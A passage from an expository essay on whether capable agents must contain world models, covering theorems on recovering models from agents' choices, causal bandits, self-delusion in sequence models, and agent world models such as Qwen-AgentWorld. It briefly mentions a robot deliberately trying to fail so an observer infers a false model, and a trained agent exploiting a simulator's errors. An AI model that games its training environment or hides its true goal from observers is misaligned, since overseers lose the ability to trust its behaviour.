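An agent may miss rare events entirely. If the door opens on 1% of pushes, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.02 even for a perfect agent, so the agent's choices may be consistent with a door that never opens.

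A second theorem concerns *myopic* agents, which only have to bring something about at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices put no limits on any transition probability. Suppose the agent wants a lamp to light and pulls the left of two levers. The left lever might work 90% of the time and the right one 5%, or both might work equally often, whether that is never, always or anything in between. Pulling the left lever is a best choice in all of these cases. The choice shows that the left lever is at least as good as the right, but an agent can store that ranking without representing how often either lever works. The theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's robots, at least where each reaction can be judged by its immediate result.

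### An experiment with agents that already had models

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 acts, where each act could lead to at most 5 states. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each length, and then used a simplified version of the procedure to recover a model from each agent's choices. For goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the shortest training to 0.034 with the longest. Deeper goals barely reduced the error, which was still 0.031 at depth 600 with the longest training.

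Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The method still worked, which suggests that good average performance is enough for it to work in practice.

If the average covers every combination of state, act and next state, as the paper describes, then the average true probability is 1 in 20, and guessing zero for every probability would give an average error of 0.05. At depth 50, only agents trained on 5,000 steps or more did better than that.

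The agents were also model-based, meaning that each one built a model from its training records and planned with it. The recovery procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent that has one, but it gives no evidence that an agent trained without a model would develop one.

### New goals and new environments

The 2025 theorems concern agents that take on new goals, unlike the 2024 theorems, which concerned agents that adapt to changed conditions. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than taking on new goals.

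Suppose the state of the world includes the air pressure and the position of a barometer's needle, and an agent can travel between towns. If the agent knows how likely each journey is to lead to each combination of pressure and needle position, it can plan for any goal about the two, such as finding both low. These probabilities don't show whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, and the agent doesn't need to know until someone jams the needle. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents' abilities may form a hierarchy, resembling Pearl's, in which each ability requires a different amount of causal knowledge.

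The gambler in the two gardens complicates this ordering. She coped with every change without knowing what effect her bet had, which an agent with many goals would have to know. The assumptions of the 2024 theorem exclude cases like hers, but in general coping with changes and achieving many goals each seem to require something that the other does not.

The knowledge required of the many-goals agent is closer to the third premise, because it concerns the agent's own acts. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) shows that the recovered probabilities are the effects of interventions, provided that choosing an act amounts to do(act). Like the gambler's bets, these probabilities do not generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The robot can be perfect at every goal without knowing, after a push that left the door shut, whether a kick would have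 opened it. In an environment without chance, however, the probabilities do determine this, because knowing them means knowing exactly what each act does.

### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. Two papers published in 2026 drop both assumptions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent with a failure rate below 50% must learn its environment even if its choices involve randomness. The observer can still recover the probabilities, though less precisely. In the door example, the limit on the observer's error for an agent with no failures rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. The method breaks down at a failure rate of 50%. A robot that tossed a coin between the bell and the light would succeed half the time for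 every value of k. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, the robot's failure rate would never exceed 50%, but an observer could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

The result for agents with incomplete information holds even if all states look the same to the agent. A blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually push the door 25 times without knowing it. Its only real decision is the first one, between the bell and the light, and to choose well it must know how often the door opens. The theorem doesn't cover how the robot could have learned this.

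Cifuentes explains that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of real states, such as the door being open. If the goals were about what the agent observes, a blindfolded agent could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the world. The proof also gives the agent unlimited time, and a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The 2025 proof uses goals that include every possible order in which 25 pushes could produce a given number of openings. An observer can instead offer the agent a choice between just two sequences, one opening or several failures in a row. Suppose the robot would rather bet on seven failures in a row than on one opening, but prefers the opening to eight failures. Then (1 − p)⁷ is at least p and (1 − p)⁸ is at most p, so p is roughly between 0.19 and 0.20.

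For incomplete information, Nayebi instead states the goals as bets about what the agent will observe after a given series of acts. Low regret then reveals something about the agent's memory, but no longer reveals the hidden states. If two corridors look identical but one ends in a locked door and the other in an open one, an agent that bets well on whether it will get through must remember something that tells them apart, such as which way it turned earlier. What it remembers need not describe the building, as long as it separates histories that call for different bets.

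This proof also requires the agent to do well only on average, rather than at every goal. If one side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate must choose the wrong side 15% of the time. If the odds are 55% to 45%, it could choose the wrong side more than half the time. Most of the information therefore comes from bets that are not close, and an agent need not distinguish between things if no bet tests the difference.

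### Knowing the world in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent meets the conditions of the 2025 theorem. They prove that if an imperfect agent considers only the current state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will exceed that rate on some goal, perhaps a very deep one.

Small faults could have this effect because they compound. An agent that performs one subgoal 99% as well as possible will perform 100 independent repetitions only 37% as well as possible, and 500 repetitions less than 1% as well. The two results don't contradict each other, because the 2025 theorem sets a maximum depth in advance. The 2026 result also excludes agents that remember what they have done. It matters mainly in practice, because a guarantee about every goal is only as good as the agent's worst performance, which may concern a part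 of the world that hardly matters.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They offer the agent a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts, and use its answers to estimate a range for the transition's probability. They certify the transition if the true probability lies in that range. Their error bound for certified transitions is tighter than the earlier one. In one comparison with n = 100, it was 0.67 percentage points instead of 5.31.

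The procedure only works if someone supplies the true probability, or a good estimate of it. So it is a way to audit an agent in a setting the auditor already understands, and would not help anyone learn about the world from the agent.

In a maze with 625 positions, the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent regularly found the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When it was sent for the pen and paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

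When an agent does badly, an observer can't tell whether it has a false model or plans poorly with a true one. Lu and colleagues prove that the same behaviour would always count as competent in some other world. So the theorems support a limited version of the third premise, in which an agent must know accurately what its actions do in the places its plans depend on, but may be wrong or ignorant about the rest.

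### Encoded and used

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Whether this refutes Brooks depends on what "model-free" means.

Suppose a learner has practised the door goals many times and stores its success rate for each. Its success rate for ringing the bell at k = 12 estimates how often 25 pushes open the door at most 12 times. Enough of these rates together describe what pushing does. An agent can therefore learn without a model, in that it only records how well its acts have worked, and an observer can still recover a model from its choices.

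The agent might not use this information as a model. If someone asked it to fetch a book from behind the door, it might look up a separate score for fetching books and ignore what its other scores imply about the door. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

As with the gambler's rules, one can reply that the list of scores would be too long to store. With 20 states and 5 acts, a goal can pick out any set of the 100 combinations of state and act, so there are about 10³⁰ goals of depth 1 alone. But the proof uses only a small family of goals, and for those the agent could use a table of 2,000 switching points, one for each combination of state, act and next state. Such a table would effectively list the transition probabilities, but the agent might use it only to answer either-or questions.

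Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had given the network a model of the game or a planning procedure.

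The researchers first trained *probes*, simple programs for reading a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. They used the probes to look for concepts useful in planning, and then examined how the network formed plans from those concepts. When they altered the plans, the network's behaviour changed. This network was choosing its moves to reach a goal, unlike the one that predicted Othello moves.

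Two more findings support the interpretation. During training, the network began to form plans at the same time as it began to play better when given extra time to compute, as one would expect if it used that time to plan. Its learned procedure also closely resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal, exploring many paths at once.

Richens and colleagues have two reservations about this kind of evidence. A probe learns from examples, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. They also warn of circular reasoning, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly when someone alters its representations is close to assuming that it already has a causal model. The Sokoban experiment mostly avoids these problems, since Bush and colleagues tested whether the altered plans affected behaviour rather than assuming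 it. It is the best evidence so far that an agent trained without a model can learn to compare acts it has not performed. But it covers only one type of network and one game with fixed rules, so it does not show that other capable agents work the same way.

### Knowing what the agent wants

Planning uses a model and a goal to produce behaviour, and other methods use behaviour and a model to infer the goal. The 2025 theorem uses behaviour and a goal to infer the model, so the observer must know what the agent is trying to do. An engineer who gives a robot its instructions usually knows this, but someone watching a mouse has to guess.

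Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure can replace the guess. One of their targets is *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which counts a mouse as directed at cheese to the extent that "it is trying to get cheese" predicts its movements. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. The measure therefore gives a score of zero for any goal that the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that if a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, whether its choices "affect" the outcome depends on how one draws the model.

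They also ask which goal to attribute to the mouse. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and in a simple maze all three goals predict the same movements. With two mice, each may be reacting to what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't settle the question either, because a probe for goals has to be trained on examples that someone has already classified as goal-directed. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

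This is persuasive if we only watch a mouse in a single maze, but experimenters can also replace the cheese, feed the mouse beforehand or make one food disgusting, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats. Each change rules out some descriptions of what the animal wants. No series of experiments will rule out all but one, since a goal can always be described more finely, but the same is true of an animal's beliefs.

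An observer who is mistaken about an agent's goal can recover a badly wrong model from its choices. Suppose the robot in the corridor understands its instructions perfectly but is trying to fail. It is offered a choice between no openings in 25 pushes and at least one. It knows that the door opens half the time, so it rings the bell and commits itself to no openings. An observer who believed that the robot was trying to succeed would conclude that the door never opens.

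## Building agents that treat their own actions as interventions, 2015 to 2026

The theorems of 2025 and 2026 describe what a capable agent must have learned, but engineers still have to decide how the agent represents its own acts. An agent that looks up what usually followed each act in past records can mistake correlation for causation, like someone who pushes up a barometer needle to avert a storm. An agent that treats its act as an intervention avoids that mistake, but an example from 2015 shows that it can still miss the best choice.

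### An impulse and an act

In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payouts it doesn't know. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes one set in a casino with two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time. Drunkenness and blinking together determine which machine a gambler wants to play, but gamblers don't know this. The machines can detect whether a gambler is drunk, and the casino has set them so that the one the gambler wants to play pays less.

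| Gambler | Lights | Impulse | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four rows are equally likely. Gamblers who play the machine they want win (10 + 20)/2 = 15% of the time, whichever machine it is. An inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random finds that each machine pays (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time, the legal minimum. But a gambler who notices which machine she wants and plays the other one wins (50 + 40)/2 = 45% of the time.

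Neither watching the gamblers nor running the randomised trial reveals any difference between the machines. A standard learning algorithm estimates the effect of do(machine 1) and do(machine 2), finds 30% for both, and does no better than a coin toss however long it plays. It ignores the impulse, which is evidence about the drink and the lights. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose choosing the machine a with the highest value of

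E(Y_a | X = x),

where x is the machine the gambler is about to play and Y_a is 1 if she would win on machine a and 0 if she would lose.

With two machines, an observer can calculate this without asking anyone about their impulses. Half the people the inspector sends to machine 1 wanted to play it, and they win 15% of the time. The other half win at some unknown rate q. The overall win rate on machine 1 in the trial is 30%, so 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q = 0.30, and q is 0.45. With three machines, each equation would contain two unknown rates, and the agent would have to run an experiment, noting each impulse before choosing a machine at random.

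In a second example, the records show a win rate of 40% on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, while a randomised trial shows 35% on machine 1 and 37.5% on machine 2. People who want machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and people who want machine 2 would win 30% of the time on machine 1. The best policy is again to play the machine one doesn't want, which wins 45% of the time, although neither dataset shows this on its own.

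The formula belongs to the top level of Pearl's hierarchy because it combines the machine a gambler would naturally play with the result of playing another. This seems to show that choosing well can require knowing more than the effects of interventions. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one reviewer made the good objection that if the gambler can notice her impulse before she plays, her task is "just" a contextual bandit, the standard problem in which an agent observes some feature of the situation and then chooses. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that standard methods work once those methods treat the gambler's intention as context.

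The gambler in the casino therefore needs only a prospective counterfactual. The impulse is a known fact, like a patient's symptom, and the gambler asks what each machine would pay someone who has it. The question looks retrospective only if one variable stands for both the impulse and the act. With separate variables, the gambler can observe the impulse and set the act.

Park and Lee's condition for which counterfactuals an experiment can measure supports this reading. An experimenter can stop a gambler, note which machine she was about to play, and send her to the other. But no experiment can measure how often a single play would have won on both machines, because that would require two conflicting versions of the same result. The gambler doesn't need to know that frequency to choose a machine.

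In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard algorithm that ignored the impulse won about 150 fewer times than the best possible player, or 30% of plays instead of 45%. An algorithm that treated the impulse as context fell short by only 11 wins, and the one Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl designed fell short by about 1. But only theirs used records of gamblers following their impulses, so it had data from the start on how rarely that won. The reviewer objected to this advantage. The improvement from 11 to about 1 shows that the records were valuable, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm reasons differently.

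If impulses have nothing to do with payouts, an agent that separates the impulse from the act must learn four rates where two would have been enough. A designer can check whether the separation is worthwhile by comparing an act's results when the agent chooses it freely with its results when it is assigned at random. A gap like the one between 15% and 30% means that whatever drives the agent's choices also affects the results.

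### When to leave a variable alone

If the casino paid most on the machine each gambler wanted, following impulses would win 45% of the time and always playing the same machine would win 30%. An agent that overrode the impulse without noting it would do worse than one that followed it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that setting every variable one can set is sometimes worse than setting only a few. But letting an agent choose which variables to set lengthens its search. With ten on-off switches, an agent that sets them all has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, while one that may also leave any switch alone has 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

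Most agents respond to their surroundings, which makes it harder to treat their acts as interventions. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) discusses someone who keeps a room always warm by turning on a heater in bad weather and leaving it off in good weather. In the records, the heater seems to make no difference to the temperature. An agent that learned from its own log could therefore conclude that the heater is useless. Recording the weather as well wouldn't help, because the log never shows bad weather with the heater off.

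Compagno and Zennaro represent such an act as an intervention that depends on what would have happened without it. They pair two copies of the causal model, one with the agent's act and one without. The person turns on the heater if the room is cold in the copy without the act. The gambler's final choice likewise depends on which machine she would have played if she had not stopped to think. The method assumes that the agent knows the causal structure and acts before outside conditions change. It suits an observer who wants to explain an agent's behaviour, but an agent still learning what its heater does would have to leave it off on some cold days.

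### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes another way an agent can misread its own acts. It studies *sequence models*, which predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from records of her choices. The model must then choose a box without being told where the prize is.

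The model has no reason to prefer either box, so it picks box 1 at random. In the records, whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was there. If the model treats its own choice like the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the actual probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

Opening the box corrects the mistake in this case, but when results are partly random, it can persist. In the second example, the best of five slot machines pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25% of the time. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitates her by drawing each choice from its prediction of what she would do next.

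Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely on an inferior machine as on the best one, so the model should lower the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, by a factor of 3. But if it also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the two steps double the odds that machine 3 is best, even though the model just lost on it.

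| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability that it is best, if the model's choices count as evidence | Probability that it is best, if they count as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Ortega and colleagues published three runs of 20 plays for each method. In one run where choices counted as evidence, the model chose machine 3 on 19 of the 20 plays, won five times overall, and never tried the best machine. In another it kept returning to a different inferior machine, and in the third it found the best one. When choices counted as interventions, the model was playing the best machine almost every time by the end of all three runs. Six runs are too few to prove much, but the doubling explains the pattern.

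The correction drops the factor of 6 and keeps the factor for the result. Ortega and colleagues write that one learns not from one's own actions "but only from their effects". An evidentialist who knew she was guessing would not apply the expert's statistics to herself, so this is not quite an argument against evidential decision theory.

However, a designer can't always discard an agent's acts as evidence. When the machines play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, each machine's move is evidence about the other's, because the same program produces both. An act is evidence about a hidden fact when the process that produced the act is also connected to that fact. The expert's choice of box is evidence about where the prize is because she knows where it is, but the model's choice isn't because it is random.

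Language models are exposed to this error because they predict each word from input that includes their own earlier text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers. When the customer corrects it, the assistant agrees that the menu has tacos, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. People who write about a menu have usually read it, so their sentences are evidence about the food, whereas the assistant was guessing. Retraining on text that contains such guesses will reinforce them. The error matters less when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear.

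To check for self-delusion, a tester can let the agent act, hide the result, and ask how confident it is about something the act cannot affect. Its confidence should be the same as before it acted.

Ortega and colleagues also propose preventing the error during training through *counterfactual teaching*. The model acts, and the expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what she would have done at that point. Training makes the model more likely to predict the expert's choice but leaves the model's own choice in the history. The model can then learn that its past choices are not evidence about the hidden fact.

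This requires an expert who is available throughout training. Records are not enough, because if the expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Records in which the expert opened box 2 can't supply the missing outcome, because in those cases the prize was in the other place. More records of the same kind would not help. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open.

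Records with hidden causes can still set limits on what an act would do. In the casino, gamblers who chose machine 1 and won make up 7.5% of all gamblers. The half who chose machine 2 might all have lost on machine 1, or all have won, so machine 1 would pay out between 7.5% and 57.5% of the time if everyone played it. These limits are too wide to help, but *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulation in which such limits were useful. Based on the records, one inferior plan could earn at most 0.63, while the best plan earned 0.68. A learner that used such limits made fewer serious mistakes than one that started with no information. When the limit was 0.99, the two learners did equally well. Using the limits never hurts in the long run, because they allow for the largest effect a hidden cause could have.

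### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Pearl has argued that a system which only fits observed data stays at the level of association, whatever its training objective. This seems to apply to a language model trained only to predict text. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn from records how to experiment, and then run its own experiments.

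Their first environment had five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. In the training records, an expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to imitate the expert. D never affected E in these records, even indirectly, but in the tests E depended strongly on D, and the network had to discover this and use it.

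The network came close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than simple rules such as following correlations or repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value. It had to intervene during the test, because observing was not enough. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to test each of those once and ignore the rest, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen.

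Lampinen and colleagues explain that learning passively is different from learning from observational data. A student who reads a report of an experiment is learning passively, but the report describes an intervention. The internet contains many such reports, including scientific papers and accounts of people debugging programs. Much of what language models read is therefore not observational data, and Pearl's restriction does not apply to it.

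The result also fits the work on self-delusion. The expert in the five-variable task based its choices on the results of its experiments, which the network could also observe, and had no private knowledge of the links. Imitating an expert that knows where the prize is would be much riskier.

Some records are not enough to identify a cause, but an explanation can supply the missing information, as the causal diagram did in the barometer problem. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape. When each unusual feature later appeared on a different object, these networks chose the object with the unusual shape.

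Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It read four worked examples in which an experimenter changed an object's features to find out which one earned a reward. It then faced a case where a different feature earned the reward, such as texture after examples in which the answer was always colour or shape. Chinchilla could apply the method to the new feature only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

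These problems were small, with a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and Chinchilla dates from 2022. The experiments show that training on text alone does not rule out learning how to intervene, but they are a poor guide to how much help a current model would need. Testers can still use the same design with newer models if they keep some causal links out of training. A system that relies on memorised links will fail on those, even if it does well on familiar ones.

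### Predicting what comes back

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how a single model of a sequence of acts and observations can serve as a policy when it predicts the next act, and as a world model when it predicts the next observation given an act. This is efficient, but both predictions are conditional probabilities learned from the same records. The second gives the effect of an act only if no hidden cause influenced both the acts in the records and the observations that followed.

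The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba built a world model for agents that work on computers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that takes the history of a session and the agent's next action, and predicts the computer's response. For example, if an agent runs a program that needs too much memory, the model should produce the resulting error message. The model covers seven kinds of environment, including web search, command lines and Android phones, and was trained on more than 10 million recorded sessions.

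The team tested it on real sessions in which five leading AI models had attempted tasks from nine existing benchmarks. In this test of prospective counterfactuals, graders compared each predicted response with the real one on five aspects of quality. The team reports that its model did significantly better than existing leading models.

But each session shows only what followed the commands an agent chose. A choice also depends on predictions about the commands it rejected, and the session contains no real responses to compare with those predictions. A model that predicts the results of sensible commands well and those of foolish ones badly could still do well on this test. To find such errors, testers would have to run the rejected commands too, which is possible on a computer they can restore to an earlier state.

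Hidden causes could also enter through the training records, some of which are public recordings of people at work. Someone who types a command to open a file usually knows that the file exists. A model trained on such sessions could learn that requested files exist, and then supply plausible contents when an agent guesses a file name. The designers reduce this risk by giving the model a description of the computer's starting state, such as the installed programs and the file layout.

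*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports two uses for its model. In the first, the model replaces real computers while another agent trains. Designers can then specify unusual situations, such as an installation that downloads completely but fails because the disk is full. The team reports that this produced larger gains than training in real environments alone. However, the agent may learn to exploit the simulator's errors and keep improving in simulation while its performance on real computers stalls.

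In the second use, a model first learns to predict the results of actions and then trains as an agent. According to the team, this improved results on seven benchmarks. The paper cites the theorem that an observer can recover a world model from any sufficiently general agent, but that theorem doesn't imply that extra training in prediction makes an agent better. The improvement also doesn't show that the agent uses its predictions when it chooses. Predicting a computer's responses also exercises reasoning and the handling of long texts, which could improve results on their own. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with an agent that had equally demanding training of another kind.

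### Checking a plan against its alternatives

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents' Actions*, built a language agent that compares acts before choosing one. It plays Crafter, a survival game with 22 goals, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The agent first has a language model list what matters in the current situation and draw causal arrows, for example from a skeleton to the player's health. It then proposes an act and compares it with waiting, doing the opposite, and doing something at random.

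If the planned act earns reward r and an alternative earns r′, the agent calculates 1/(1 + e^−(r − r′)), which is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and higher when the planned act earns more. It averages this value over the three alternatives and reconsiders if the average is 0.5 or less. For example, if one alternative earns 1 and the planned act and the other two alternatives earn 0, the average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.27)/3 = 0.42, so the agent reconsiders.

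The scores in the table are percentages, and an agent has to do well across many goals to get a high one. Human experts score 50.5%.

| Agent | After 1 million steps | After 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.4 | 36.1 |
| Causal-aware LLMs, which use fixed causal knowledge | 18.9 | 33.6 |
| AdaRefiner, a language agent without causal knowledge | 15.8 | 28.2 |
| Achievement Distillation, which exploits the structure of the goals | 21.8 | not reported |
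| Full method without the causal arrows | 16.4 | not reported |
| Full method without the comparison of acts | 17.8 | not reported |
| Full method without either | 15.6 | not reported |

The full method beats the other language agents, though Achievement Distillation does slightly better after a million steps. The last three rows better show what comparing acts contributes. On its own, the comparison raises the score from 15.6 to 16.4, less than the variation between runs. The score rises from 17.8 to 20.4 when the comparison is added to an agent that already has the causal arrows. So simulating alternatives seems to help mainly when the agent also has a description of what affects what.

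The comparison may achieve so little alone because the method scores acts only by their immediate reward. A step towards distant iron therefore scores no better than standing still. When none of the four acts earns an immediate reward, the average is exactly 0.5 and the agent reconsiders its plan without any evidence against it. The three alternatives may also all be poor, so beating them doesn't show that an act is good.

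Fu and colleagues copy the game in its current state and try each alternative in the copy, so the agent doesn't predict the rewards itself, either. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can gain from an almost perfect model of the consequences, which few agents outside a game will have. Despite the method's name, its counterfactuals are prospective, because the agent uses them to revise an action it hasn't yet taken.

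### Replaying what the agent did not do

An agent could also learn from the options it rejected in past decisions. This can be useful when it has since discovered something, such as a blocked food tray, or when known rules determine the immediate result of a rejected action, as in chess.

When results depend on chance, an agent that imagines having acted differently must make up the result itself, and it may again mistake its own output for evidence. Suppose it has played a slot machine 10 times and won 3. It estimates a 30% chance of winning, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. It then imagines having played this machine on 90 occasions when it played another, and credits itself with 27 wins. The estimate is still 30%, but if the agent counts the imagined plays as real, the standard error falls to about 5 points. The agent has learned nothing from the imagined plays, but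 the smaller error may lead it to stop testing a machine that is actually the best.

A designer can prevent this by marking imagined results and never counting them as observations. In counterfactual teaching, by contrast, reviewing a past choice does add information, because the expert who says what she would have done knows something the agent does not.
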